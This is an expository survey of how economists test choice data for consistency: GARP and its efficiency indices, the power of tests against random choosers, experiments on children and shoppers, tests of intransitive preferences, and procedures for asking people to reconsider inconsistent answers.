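The shopper's violation is visible after the second step. In the example with the apple, the loaf and the cheese, the third step adds an arrow from the apple to the cheese by way of the loaf, and the fourth finds the strict arrow from the cheese back to the apple. With 50 purchases, the third step takes at most 50³ = 125,000 checks, which a computer completes almost instantly.

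The result doesn't depend on the size of the budgets. According to *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026), dividing each set of prices by what the person spent doesn't change whether the data pass. After this division, the shopper's matrix has 1s on the diagonal and 0.8s elsewhere, which means each rejected bundle was 20% cheaper than the chosen one.

When people choose from menus instead of budgets, the analyst needs another way to identify strict preferences. Dziewulski and colleagues describe Marcel Richter's version, the congruence axiom, for data that record every option the person finds acceptable. An acceptable option is strictly preferred to any available option that the person does not accept. The analyst then searches for cycles in the same way as with budgets.

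### Measuring the size of a violation

Researchers have proposed several indices of how badly a set of choices fails GARP.

To find Afriat's efficiency index, the analyst shrinks all the budgets by the same proportion until the violation disappears. If a bundle counts as rejected only when it cost at most 90% of what the shopper spent, the limit is €9, so both €8 bundles still count and the violation remains. At 80%, each rejected bundle costs exactly the limit, so neither preference is strict and GARP holds. The shopper's efficiency index is therefore 0.8. In larger data sets, the analyst repeatedly runs the GARP test at the midpoint of the range in which the index must lie and keeps the half that contains it.

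Varian's index allows a different reduction for each budget. Removing one arrow breaks the shopper's cycle, so we can shrink one budget to just under 80% and leave the other unchanged, for an average of 0.9. Averaging is one of several ways to combine the reductions, and Demuynck and Hjertstrand note that the result can depend on which one the analyst uses.

The Houtman-Maks index is the largest share of choices that together satisfy GARP. Dropping either of the shopper's two purchases removes the violation, so the index is 0.5. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025), the lowest possible value with N choices is 1/N, so 0.5 is the minimum for two purchases.

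The money pump index measures how much a trader could earn from the contradiction. The trader buys (2, 4) at week 1 prices and (4, 2) at week 2 prices, for €8 each, and sells each to the shopper for €10 in the other week. The profit of €4 is 20% of the €20 the shopper spends, so the index is 0.2. If there are several cycles, the index is usually the average over all of them.

Dean and Martin's minimum cost index is based on deleting arrows until no violation remains. Each deletion ignores a saving, and the index is the smallest total saving that must be ignored, divided by total spending. Deleting one arrow removes the shopper's violation and ignores a saving of €2 out of total spending of €20, so the index is 0.1.

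The indices diverge when there are more data. Suppose the shopper makes another 48 purchases of €10 each, none of which is part of a cycle.

| Index | Value for perfect coherence | The two purchases alone | The same two among 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Varian (average) | 1 | 0.9 | 0.996 |
| Houtman-Maks | 1 | 0.5 | 0.98 |
| Money pump | 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Minimum cost | 0 | 0.1 | 0.004 |

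The efficiency and money pump indices still show a 20% contradiction, even though the other 48 purchases are consistent. The efficiency index shows how serious the worst contradiction is, but the Houtman-Maks index is better for estimating how many answers to ask about again.

Ease of computation also affects which index researchers use. In *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, Polisson and Quah (2024) attribute the popularity of the efficiency index mainly to how easy it is to calculate. With every known method, the time needed to compute the Houtman-Maks index or the average money pump index can grow extremely fast as the number of choices increases. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) represents the purchases as a graph whose arrows are weighted by the possible savings. Other researchers average only over cycles of two purchases.

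### How often random choices would pass

Passing GARP is weak evidence of coherence if almost anyone would pass. Consider a shopper who picks a point on each budget line at random, with every point equally likely. The lines cross at 3⅓ apples and 3⅓ loaves. In week 1 the shopper can buy up to 5 apples, and only the third of the line with more than 3⅓ apples would have been affordable in week 2. Likewise, only a third of the week 2 line was affordable in week 1. GARP fails only if both choices fall in those thirds, which happens one time in nine, so the random shopper passes eight times out of nine.

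A third budget line helps considerably. If both goods cost €3 and the shopper has €20, the new line passes through the point where the first two cross. A random choice on its apple-heavy half conflicts with a third of the possible week 2 choices, and one on its loaf-heavy half conflicts with a third of the possible week 1 choices. In either case, the chance of a violation is now one in three.

Bronars' measure of power, from 1987, is the probability that uniformly random choices fail the test. It is 0.11 for the original two lines and 0.33 for the three. Selten proposed a way to combine power with the pass rate, and Beatty and Crawford applied it to revealed preference tests:

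predictive success = pass rate − (1 − power).

The term in brackets is the pass rate of random choosers. If 90% of real shoppers pass on the two original lines, predictive success is 0.90 − 0.89 = 0.01, so the model predicts barely better than chance. The measure runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means people pass less often than random choosers.

The same problem undermines fixed cut-offs for the efficiency index. Researchers often treat a score of 0.95 as close enough to coherent, but Afriat's theorem gives no basis for choosing that number. The score is a share of a budget, not a probability, so it should not be read like a 95% confidence level. On the two original lines, 91% of random choosers would reach 0.95 and about 93% would reach 0.9. These proportions depend on the design. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports simulations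 of a task with 22 lines in which only 1.5% of random choosers scored above 0.9. An analyst who needs a cut-off can simulate random choices on the actual budget lines and see which scores are rare.

Uniformly random choice is a questionable benchmark, since few people would spend their whole budget on one good as readily as on a mixture. Researchers can instead draw each simulated choice from the choices that other participants made on the same budget.

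### Experiments with budget lines

Harbaugh, Krause and Berry, in *GARP for Kids* (2001), tested whether children choose coherently. They had 31 second graders, 42 sixth graders and 55 economics undergraduates pick one combination of bags of crisps and boxes of juice from each of 11 lists. Each list showed three to seven combinations on a single budget line, so the children didn't need to do any arithmetic. Participants had at least 30 seconds per list and could revise their answers in a second round. The experimenters then picked one list, offered a last chance to change the answer, and handed over the chosen snacks. They measured violations by counting how many of a person's 11 choices conflicted with at least one other.

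| Group | Average violations | Average efficiency index | No violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second graders (about 7 years old) | 4.3 | 0.93 | 26% |
| Sixth graders (about 11) | 2.1 | 0.96 | 62% |
| Undergraduates (about 21) | 2.0 | 0.94 | 65% |
| Random, weighted by participants' choices | 8.3 | 0.75 | 2% |

Predictive success, measured against the random choices in the last row, is 0.24 for second graders, 0.60 for sixth graders and 0.63 for undergraduates. Seven-year-olds are clearly not choosing at random, and most of the improvement comes before the age of 11. The efficiency index hardly shows this improvement. The second graders made twice as many inconsistent choices as the undergraduates but scored almost the same, which suggests that many of their contradictions were small. Mathematical ability had no significant relationship with coherence, although the data covered only 37 sixth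 graders.

Harbaugh and colleagues first tried to use economics graduate students and faculty as the adult comparison. These participants knew the theory and were anxious to avoid embarrassing violations, so most chose bundles at the ends of the lists, which they knew would guarantee a pass. Some of the most coherent choices in the study were therefore poor evidence of which snacks people wanted.

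With a graphical interface, researchers can collect many more choices. Choi, Fisman and colleagues describe such a design in *Revealing Preferences Graphically* (2007). Each person sees 50 budget lines on a screen and clicks on a point on each. The point divides tokens between two accounts, and the computer pays out one of them, chosen with equal probability. To check the power of the design, they simulated 25,000 people who chose at random on 5, 10, 15, 20 or 50 lines. Many random choosers had high efficiency scores when there were few lines, and the scores fell as the number of lines grew.

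Chen and colleagues report an average efficiency index of 0.937 for the 2007 experiments with this task and 0.881 for a 2014 study in which Choi and co-authors gave portfolio choices to members of a Dutch household panel. The 2014 study also linked coherence to household wealth, and researchers have since used the index as a general measure of how well people make decisions.

If the index measures a general ability, people who score well in one setting should score well in others. Chen and colleagues tested this with 1,055 customers of a Chinese supermarket chain. The customers divided tokens between two accounts in 22 rounds, and the researchers also had 24 months of their meat and vegetable purchases. The average efficiency index was 0.941 in the experiment and 0.946 in the supermarket, but the two scores were uncorrelated across people. The result was the same with the Houtman-Maks, money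 pump and minimum cost indices.

The average index was about 0.94 in both settings, but this was good evidence of utility maximisation in the experiment and poor evidence in the supermarket. Chen and colleagues kept each person's budgets, shuffled how they had divided their spending, and compared the original score with the scores of 10,000 shuffled versions. At the 5% level, 77% of people in the experiment made choices that were more coherent than the shuffled versions, compared with only 23% in the supermarket.

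In a second experiment with 302 people, scores from dividing tokens under risk correlated moderately with scores from sharing money with someone else (0.41). Scores from sharing money correlated less with scores from buying food (0.25). Within the supermarket data, correlations between types of food or between years were all below 0.2. These results count against using one score as a measure of general decision-making ability. They matter less to an analyst who only wants to know whether one set of choices can support a utility function.

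### What the indices do and do not measure

Many empirical papers interpret an efficiency index of 0.8 as a sign that the person is wasting 20% of their income. Echenique (2021), in *On the meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that spending is wasteful only relative to a goal the person could have reached for less money. That goal cannot be the utility the person is maximising, because no utility function fits their choices.

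The shopper could also have bought the same two bundles for €4 less by swapping the weeks, a saving of 20% on the €20 spent. This matches the index of 0.8 only because the example is symmetrical. Echenique gives another case with an index of 0.8 in which swapping the purchases saves 35%. Polisson and Quah describe a person who buys (1, 1) when both goods cost 1 and (2, 2) when both cost 2, perhaps because the second purchase is for a festival. Swapping would save 20%, but the choices satisfy GARP and the index is 1.

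Polisson and Quah defend the index with a more precise interpretation. A score of 0.8 means that there is a utility function for which the person never overspends by more than about 20% to reach the utility they get. For any other well-behaved utility function, they overspend by about 20% or more on at least one purchase. Echenique accepts this wording and recommends it to other researchers. This is a much weaker claim than saying the person wastes a fifth of their income, because the overspending may occur in only one purchase out of 50.

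Echenique's second objection is to ranking people by their scores. He imagines that Alice and Bob each switch between two sets of tastes, one favouring the first good and the other the second. Alice uses the first set in nine periods out of ten, while Bob alternates. Both have an efficiency index of 0.8, although Alice's preferences are far more stable. The Houtman-Maks index does separate them in this case. Alice scores 0.9 because dropping one of her ten choices makes the rest coherent, while Bob scores 0.5 because five of his have to be dropped.

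He also constructs pairs in which the person whose tastes change more gets the higher efficiency score, and says the point extends to Varian's index and the money pump index. These pairs are less persuasive because they depend on a particular way of measuring the distance between two sets of tastes.

*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) points out that describing a violation as a change in preferences requires some knowledge of those preferences, which nobody can observe. Describing it as cost inefficiency requires only prices and purchases. The two descriptions are not equivalent, so a low index does not show that someone's tastes have changed.

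A single score can also hide what kind of mistake a person makes. Engle-Warnick and Mishagina asked people to divide money between themselves and someone else on 41 budget lines with different exchange rates. For each inconsistent choice, they calculated which prices would have made it consistent. In the most common pattern, people chose as if extreme prices were closer to average. Participants with identical scores on the standard indices sometimes showed quite different patterns. The exact tests and indices don't model random variation in choices, so researchers can't use them to distinguish a systematic pattern of this kind from random mistakes.

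Pooled purchases can also violate GARP when no individual does, for example if one partner in a couple ate everything from week 1 and the other ate everything from week 2. Demuynck and Hjertstrand describe tests for such households, which look for a way to divide the purchases so that each member's share is coherent. A couple with only two purchases always passes, because each partner can be assigned one of them, so these tests need more data than a test of one person.

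### Why passing GARP does not establish expected utility

The GARP test is the same for money in two accounts as for apples and loaves. Suppose the shopper's two goods are euros in two accounts, and a coin toss decides which one pays out. The bundles (4, 2) and (2, 4) then offer the same gamble, an even chance of €4 or €2. The week 1 purchase is a mistake by itself, because the same budget would have bought (2, 6), an even chance of €2 or €6. But a single purchase can never violate GARP.

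The better gamble first-order stochastically dominates the other, meaning that it offers at least as high a chance of getting more than any given amount, and a higher chance for some amounts. Dziewulski and colleagues explain how to add dominance to the test. The analyst draws arrows from each choice to every gamble that an affordable gamble dominates, whether or not the dominated gamble was affordable. The week 1 purchase gets a strict arrow to itself, so it fails the test.

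Expected utility makes further demands. Suppose someone makes three choices between gambles with even odds and has a strict preference each time.

| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| €0 or €50 | €10 or €40 |
| €10 or €20 | €0 or €30 |
| €30 or €40 | €20 or €50 |

No gamble appears twice, so the choices contain no cycle, and some ranking of all six gambles fits them and respects dominance. But the choices are inconsistent with expected utility. Under expected utility, the first choice implies u(0) + u(50) > u(10) + u(40), and the other two give similar inequalities. When we add the three inequalities, each side is the sum of the utilities of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50, yet the left side must be strictly greater. This is a contradiction, so no utility function for money can explain the choices, whether the person likes or dislikes risk.

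A test of expected utility therefore looks for utilities of the individual amounts that satisfy all such inequalities at once. A budget line makes this difficult because the person rejects infinitely many gambles with each choice. Polisson, Quah and Renou (2020) showed that the analyst needs to compare each choice only with affordable gambles whose payoffs are all either zero or amounts that occur in the data. They calculated efficiency indices for expected utility, for rank-dependent utility (which lets people weight probabilities) and for other models of choice under risk.

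The index for expected utility can't be higher than the ordinary one, because it allows fewer utility functions to fit the choices. If a person scores 0.98 on the ordinary index and 0.80 on the index for expected utility, their choices are close to coherent but fit expected utility badly. A risk-aversion parameter estimated from expected utility would misdescribe the person, and asking them to correct their answers would be the wrong remedy.

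## Telling random error from real intransitivity

An analyst who finds a cycle has to consider whether someone with transitive preferences could have produced it by making mistakes or changing their mind. Answers to repeated questions are the best evidence to check first.

### How often people reverse their answers

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, gives data on 327 people who chose between five gambles and saw each of the ten pairs twice. On average, 16% of them changed their choice the second time they saw a pair, ranging from 7% to 22% depending on the pair. Some people were much more reliable than others, and 183 of the 327 reversed themselves on at most one pair.

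If a person's preference stays the same, a reversal means exactly one of the two answers was wrong. If each answer has probability e of being wrong and errors are independent, the probability of a reversal is 2e(1 − e), whichever option the person prefers. A reversal rate of 18% implies an error rate of 10%. Birnbaum's estimates of e range from 4% to 13%.

From A to E, the gambles offered larger prizes with lower chances of winning. Error rates were 11% to 13% for choices between neighbouring gambles, which were the most alike, and 4% to 10% for the other pairs. Birnbaum lists misreading, pressing the wrong button, faulty memory and variation in how people evaluate the same gamble as sources of error. He compares the task to lifting two gold coins, of 100 and 105 grams, once each and judging which is heavier. People choose the lighter coin about 20% of the time.

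### Cycles from error alone

Suppose a person ranks A above B and B above C, and gives a wrong answer about each pair with independent probability e. Their answers can form a cycle in two ways. If only the answer about A and C is wrong, they choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, which has probability e(1 − e)². If only the answer about A and C is right, the cycle runs in the opposite direction, with probability e²(1 − e). The total is

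e(1 − e)² + e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e).

This is half the reversal rate, so an analyst who has repeated some questions can estimate how many cycles to expect. The table shows the expected number for ten options, which form 120 triples.

| Error rate | Reversals on repeated questions | Triples that form a cycle | Expected cycles among 120 triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9% | 2.0% | 2.4 |
| 10% | 18% | 9% | 10.8 |
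| 20% | 32% | 16% | 19.2 |
| 50% (coin flips) | 50% | 25% | 30 |

We should therefore expect eleven cycles from someone with a strict ranking and a 10% error rate. Eleven would be surprisingly many if the error rate were 2%, so we need to know the error rate to interpret a count of cycles.

The benchmark is less accurate when error rates differ between pairs. Birnbaum estimates error rates of 12% for A and B, 13% for B and C, and 6% for A and C. For someone who ranks the gambles in the order A, B, C, the chance of a cycle is 0.88 × 0.87 × 0.06 + 0.12 × 0.13 × 0.94, or 6.1%. Using the average error rate in the simple formula gives 9.3%.

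The number of cycles also depends on which answer is wrong. *Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) gives the example of a person who ranks 102 options from 0 (worst) to 101 (best). Choosing 0 over 2 by mistake creates one cycle, while choosing 0 over 101 creates 100.

Some researchers have looked for intransitivity by checking whether cycles in one direction outnumber cycles in the other, but error alone can produce this asymmetry. At an error rate of 10%, a person who ranks A above B and B above C produces one cycle 8.1% of the time and the opposite cycle 0.9% of the time.

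Repeating all three questions is more informative. Someone who really prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, with a 10% error rate, gives those three answers 72.9% of the time, nine times as often as someone with the same error rate who ranks A, B, C. Each round that shows this cycle therefore multiplies the odds of a real cyclic preference by nine. If one person in a hundred has that preference and everyone else ranks A, B, C, one such round raises the probability from 1% to 8%, two raise it to 45% and three to 88%. The calculation assumes independent errors, so it would be misleading if the respondent misread the same question in the same way every time.

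### Transitivity for choice probabilities

When people answer each question many times, the analyst can estimate the probability of each choice and check whether these probabilities are consistent with transitive preferences. Stochastic transitivity has three common versions, all of which apply when P(A over B) and P(B over C) are both at least one half.

- Weak stochastic transitivity requires P(A over C) to be at least one half.
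- Moderate stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as high as the smaller of the other two probabilities.
- Strong stochastic transitivity requires it to be at least as high as the larger.

Suppose a person chooses A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires them to choose A over C at least 50% of the time, the moderate version at least 70%, and the strong version at least 80%. The Bradley-Terry model always satisfies the strong version because its log-odds for A over C are the sum of those for A over B and B over C. A person who has one fixed ranking and errs less than half the time on each pair satisfies the weak version, but not necessarily the others.

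A different condition applies if people make no errors but their ranking varies from one occasion to the next. Suppose someone chooses A over B 90% of the time and B over C 90% of the time. At least one of these preferences is absent on at most 10% + 10% = 20% of occasions. On the remaining 80% or more, the person prefers A to B and B to C, so a transitive ranking must also put A above C. In general,

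P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

This is the triangle condition, and it must hold however we label the three options. With five options or fewer, the condition is also sufficient, meaning that some mixture of strict rankings produces exactly those choice probabilities whenever every triple satisfies it.

Regenwetter and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two kinds of condition with a student whose adviser chooses where they meet. The adviser always chooses the place nearest to where she is teaching, which gives the ranking ABC on Mondays, BCA on Wednesdays and CAB on Fridays. When the student offers her two places, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three. This violates weak stochastic transitivity, and the student doubts the adviser's rationality. But each day's ranking is transitive, and the triangle condition holds because 2/3 + 2/3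 − 1/3 = 1. Pooling three people with these rankings produced the same cycle earlier, which is known in voting as Condorcet's paradox.

The triangle condition can also be misleading. The table compares the adviser with three cases based on examples from Birnbaum's 2011 paper and from *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals* (Birnbaum, 2021).

| The person's true preferences | A over B | B over C | A over C | Weak stochastic transitivity | Triangle condition |
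|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABC, BCA and CAB, a third of the time each | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Holds |
| Always ABC, with error rates of 10%, 10% and 30% | 90% | 90% | 70% | Holds | Fails |
| A over B over C over A two-thirds of the time, the opposite cycle one-third | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Holds |
| Each of the two cycles a third of the time, ABC the other third | 67% | 67% | 67% | Holds | Holds |

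The first and third people have the same choice probabilities, although the first never has a cyclic preference and the third always does. No test that uses only these probabilities can tell them apart, however many answers the analyst collects.

### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for intransitive preferences comes from an experiment that the psychologist Amos Tversky published in 1969. He used five gambles, ordered so that each had a slightly larger prize and a slightly smaller chance of winning than the one before. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in chances between neighbouring gambles and choose the larger prize. He expected the same people to notice the large difference in chances between the first and last gambles and choose the safer one, which would complete a cycle.

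Tversky screened 18 volunteers and kept eight who seemed prone to such cycles. Each chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other questions in between. He counted one gamble as preferred to another if the person chose it more than half the time, and concluded from violations of weak stochastic transitivity that some people's preferences were intransitive. In 1985, Iverson and Falmagne corrected the statistical test and found that only one of the violations was significant. Regenwetter and colleagues counted more than 600 citations of Tversky's article over 20 years and fewer than 25 of the correction.

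Regenwetter and colleagues objected to the condition itself as well as the statistics, because the adviser in their example violates it despite having transitive rankings. When they reanalysed the data with the triangle condition, six of the eight participants violated it to some extent, but only one did so significantly. They also repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students, using three sets of gambles: an updated version of Tversky's, one with equal expected values, and one with prizes such as film rentals and coffees. Only two of the 54 resulting data sets, both from the same student, showed significant violations. Testing at the 5% level would produce two or three by chance.

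The new data also show that counting cycles reveals little about whether preferences are intransitive. Each set of gambles contained ten triples, and each student went through all the pairs 20 times, so each data set had 200 opportunities for a cycle. The two data sets with significant violations had 29 and 46 cycles. Those without significant violations had between 0 and 55, and someone choosing by coin flip would average 50.

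To check the power of their test, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 data sets from randomly chosen probabilities that violated the triangle condition, and the test rejected 76.6% of them. This is good evidence that the test can detect such violations, but the simulation did not include people like those in the last two rows of the table, whose cyclic preferences satisfy the condition.

### The true-and-error model

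Birnbaum agrees that weak stochastic transitivity is a poor test and that the evidence for Tversky's cycles is thin. But he objects that Regenwetter and colleagues also analysed only how often people made each choice, not which answers occurred together. Nobody can now check the combinations of answers in Tversky's experiment because the surviving data don't include them.

His alternative is the true-and-error model. It assumes that a person's true preferences, which may be intransitive, stay fixed during a short session but can change between sessions. It also assumes that each question has its own error rate and that errors are independent. The analyst asks every question at least twice per session and uses reversals within a session to estimate the error rates. The combinations of answers are then used to estimate how often the person has each set of true preferences.

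Three options allow eight possible sets of strict preferences, two of which are cycles. The analyst fits the model once with all eight and once with the cycles excluded. If excluding them makes the fit significantly worse, the analyst rejects transitivity.

In an example Birnbaum constructs, a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A in 71 of 200 rounds. The choice proportions satisfy the triangle condition (0.795 + 0.600 − 0.405 = 0.99). But the model fits the combinations of answers within rounds almost perfectly if the person has this cyclic preference 66% of the time and the ranking A, C, B the other 34%, with error rates of about 20%. No transitive version of the model fits nearly as well.

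A second objection is that people's answers may not be independent. The test that Regenwetter and colleagues used assumes that people draw a new ranking for every question, so one answer doesn't help to predict the next. Birnbaum compared the 20 rounds of their experiment and found that, for 15 of the 18 students, rounds further apart agreed less, which suggests that preferences drifted. In *Reply*, Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), including Regenwetter, argue that Birnbaum's later tests of independence have unknown false-positive rates and that the results do not replicate within participants. Birnbaum responds that the critics' own simulations gave a p-value of 0.047 where his method gave 0.05, so his method is, if anything, slightly cautious.

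Birnbaum's third objection is that a model without errors can be too strict. Some people occasionally choose a gamble that is worse than the alternative in every respect. With enough data, an analyst who allows no errors would have to reject every theory that rules out such choices, even if people make them only by mistake.

One student's choices show why the two sides can disagree about the same data. Birnbaum points out that this student chose C over B 80% of the time, D over C 85%, E over D 90%, and B over E 80%. Any transitive ranking agrees with at most three of these four choices, so under a mixture of rankings the percentages could total at most 300%, but they total 335%. Regenwetter and colleagues' test gives a p-value of 0.09, which is not significant. Birnbaum found the complete cycle in 12 of the 20 rounds. With transitive rankings and independent answers, the probability of a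 complete cycle in each round would be at most (3/4)⁴, or 32%, so 12 or more cycles would occur less than 1% of the time. He still does not consider the case settled, because he could have looked for such a cycle in any of five sets of four gambles.

Analyses using the true-and-error model have found few cycles with gambles like Tversky's. Birnbaum reports a 2007 estimate that only 1% of people had truly intransitive preferences among three such gambles. His 2021 experiment used gambles that Butler and Pogrebna had designed to produce a different kind of cycle. In one example, X pays £15, £15 or £3 with equal chances, Y always pays £10, and Z pays £27, £5 or £5 with equal chances. X has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Y, Y has a 2/3 chance of paying more than Z, and Z has a 5/9 chance of paying more than X. Anyone who always picks the gamble more likely to pay more will therefore choose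 X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X.

Birnbaum asked 22 people each question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Seven showed significant evidence of intransitive preferences at least some of the time, and 14 showed evidence that their true preferences changed. These intransitive preferences are harder to dismiss as random error than those Tversky reported, because Birnbaum estimated each person's error rates from repeated answers within the same session.

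The model can miss intransitivity if someone switches from one cyclic preference to the opposite one partway through a round of questions, because the answers can then look transitive. Birnbaum cites simulations in which the test of transitivity still gave the right answer when preferences changed during a session, but such simulations cover only the kinds of change that researchers thought to include. The model also needs a lot of data for a strict test. With three options, six of the eight possible combinations of answers are transitive, so the test is easy to pass. With five options, only 120 of 1,024 combinations are transitive, which makes the test much stricter, but an analyst would need thousands of answers to estimate how often each combination occurs.

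The dispute is therefore mainly about method. Both sides think Tversky's experiment provides weak evidence of intransitive preferences, though Birnbaum suspects that a few of his participants really had them. Regenwetter and colleagues accept that a mixture of intransitive preferences might also explain their data, but prefer the simpler transitive model. Ranyard and Taylor, in *Intransitivity and transitivity of preferences*, review six replications and report that a model in which people compare gambles one attribute at a time fits most individuals very well. Many of these people violate weak stochastic transitivity in the way the model predicts, but a mixture of transitive rankings can violate it too.

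### Errors in purchases

Purchase records rarely show the same decision twice, so they can't be used to estimate a reversal rate, and they may also be wrong. The shopper in the earlier example bought 4 apples and 2 loaves in week 1, then 2 apples and 4 loaves in week 2, when the prices were swapped. If the records came from a survey, the shopper might have misremembered week 1 and actually bought 3 apples and 4 loaves, which would also have cost €10. That bundle would have cost €11 in week 2, more than the shopper spent that week, so the two choices would no longer contradict each other.

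A test that allows for measurement error checks whether the true purchases could have satisfied the axioms, given plausible errors in the records. The analyst must limit the errors, because large enough errors could explain any records. *Stochastic Revealed Preferences with Measurement Error* (Aguiar and Kashaev, 2021) takes this approach. According to *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data* (Dembo, 2019), that test applies only to consumption data and requires pooling individuals, so it can't show whether one particular shopper is coherent.

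Dembo's own method is for individuals, and it assumes that the records are mostly right. With some fixed probability, a person chooses at random from the menu. Otherwise, they follow their stable preferences. Two choices that follow those preferences never contradict each other, so every contradiction between two choices involves at least one error. If one purchase conflicts with ten others that are consistent among themselves, a single error could explain all ten conflicts. With only the shopper's two purchases, we can't tell which one might be the error.

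Dembo applied the method to 47 people in the 2007 experiment by Choi and colleagues. The middle half had estimated error rates between 5% and 14.5%, or roughly three to seven of each person's 50 choices. These estimates come from a preliminary draft and assume that errors are sporadic, which isn't true of someone who rounds every choice to a convenient number.

Dembo also proves that, under certain conditions on the menus and errors, anyone with a constant positive error rate will almost certainly violate the axioms if the experiment goes on long enough. In the earlier example, a person with a 10% error rate has a 91% chance of avoiding a cycle in one triple, but only a 39% chance of avoiding cycles in all of ten triples with no pairs in common. A pass-or-fail test therefore makes people look less coherent as they answer more questions. The Houtman-Maks index underestimates the number of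 errors, because a mistaken choice does not always contradict the others.

### Several preferences or one with errors

The adviser's choices and a careless person's choices can both form cycles. Better questions might reduce the careless person's errors, but the adviser hasn't made any. *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data* (Liang, 2016) proposes a way to separate the two explanations by counting how many rankings an analyst needs to explain the choices.

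Two existing methods each rely on a single explanation for inconsistent choices. The Houtman-Maks approach finds the one ranking that explains the most choices and treats the rest as errors. Kalai and colleagues allow no errors and add rankings until every choice is the best available option under at least one of them. Liang allows for both explanations by penalising each additional ranking and each unexplained choice, then minimising the total penalty.

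In her main example, people choose from restaurant menus with up to ten main dishes. Some menus include frogs' legs, which nobody orders but which suggest a skilled chef. People prefer dishes that are hard to cook when frogs' legs are on the menu, and easy ones otherwise. They also make some random errors. The best single ranking explains 47% of the choices, and the best two explain 93%. A third adds only 3 percentage points, and explaining every choice would probably take six rankings.

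If each ranking adds a penalty of 0.10 to the share of choices left unexplained, the total is 0.63 with one ranking, 0.27 with two and 0.34 with three. Two rankings also give the lowest total for any penalty between about 0.03 and 0.46. Liang suggests checking for this kind of stability, because the right number of rankings should not depend on the exact penalty.

The method works only if the rankings lead to clearly different choices and errors are rare enough to look idiosyncratic. The menus must also contain more than two options. With pairwise choices, any ranking and its exact reverse together explain every possible answer, so the analyst would never need more than two rankings. Even with larger menus, different sets of rankings often explain the same choices. Liang shows that an analyst may be able to tell how many rankings a person has but not what they are.

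Recording the context of each choice can solve this problem. Liang shows that, under certain conditions, an analyst with this information can recover the rankings themselves. If the student had written down the day of each meeting, three separate lists would have shown three transitive rankings and no errors.

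## Asking people to reconsider inconsistent choices

The student could also have shown the adviser her three choices and asked her to explain them. In reconciliation, the analyst shows decision makers their contradictory answers and lets them change some, all or none. People can then correct their mistakes and keep the preferences they are willing to defend, as long as they don't feel pressured to agree with the analyst.

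Much of the research concerns the independence axiom, which requires that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble, in the same proportions, does not change which one a person prefers. Suppose someone prefers €3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of €4,000, but prefers a 20% chance of €4,000 to a 25% chance of €3,000. These choices violate the axiom, because each option in the second pair is a 25% chance of getting the corresponding option in the first pair, and otherwise nothing. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first choice implies u(3,000) > 0.8u(4,000), but the second implies 0.2u(4,000) > 0.25u(3,000), or equivalently 0.8u(4,000) > u(3,000), which contradicts the first.

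The economist Maurice Allais thought that choices of this kind could be reasonable. Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, had made similar choices himself but decided they were a mistake. After reversing his preference, he wrote in 1954, "I have corrected an error" (quoted in Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022, *When Choices Are Mistakes*). Later experiments tested whether other people would agree with him.

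### The first experiments

Kenneth MacCrimmon ran the pioneering study on business executives in 1968. According to *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020), the executives made some choices, read arguments for and against five principles of decision theory, and discussed the principles with MacCrimmon for about half an hour. He then let them revise their choices. Most choices agreed with the principles either from the start or after the discussion.

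Later researchers worried that MacCrimmon had unintentionally led the executives to give the answers they thought he wanted. Psychologists and economists call this an experimenter demand effect.

In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky used written arguments instead. They gave 29 people hypothetical choices, and violations of Savage's version of the axiom persisted after participants had read the case for it. In another experiment, participants read arguments for both sides before choosing. Benjamin and colleagues call the results puzzling because most people chose in line with expected utility in a problem of Allais's type, yet participants rated the argument against the axiom as more compelling.

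Slovic and Tversky also described a trade-off that affects all later designs. The more an experimenter does to make sure people understand an axiom and its appeal, the more pressure those people may feel to accept it.

### A step-by-step procedure

Benjamin and colleagues show people the same decision in two forms instead of presenting arguments. For example, a prize won only if two coin tosses both land heads is equivalent to a 25% chance of the same prize. Someone who chooses differently in the two cases can see the conflict without learning the name of an axiom. An analyst can adapt this procedure as follows.

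1. Collect all the answers before mentioning any conflict.
2. Show the two conflicting answers on one screen and describe them neutrally. Benjamin and colleagues wrote that people had chosen one option in one question "but" the other option in another, and later recommended replacing "but" with "and".
3. Ask whether the situations differ enough to justify different choices. If the person says yes, leave the answers alone and ask why.
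4. If the person says no, offer every possible revision. They can choose the first option in both questions, choose the second option in both, swap the two answers, or decide to keep them after all. For a cycle, invite them to rank the options, with a box to tick if they would rather not.
5. Show what the revised answers would look like, ask for confirmation, and record the reason for the change.
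6. Include placebo cases, in which the two answers already agree, and ask the same question about them.
7. Check the revised answers for new conflicts, since changing one answer can contradict others.

Benjamin and colleagues tested the procedure on 596 Cornell students, who made hypothetical choices between retirement investments that determined how much they could spend each year from age 65. Each student answered 36 screens of questions, which presented the same investments in seven ways. In one wave, the researchers invited students back two to four weeks later, and 237 returned.

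The researchers also tried to make contradictions seem acceptable. Before choosing, the students read about a game-show winner who prefers the first prize to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. More than half said they could imagine feeling that way about some choices.

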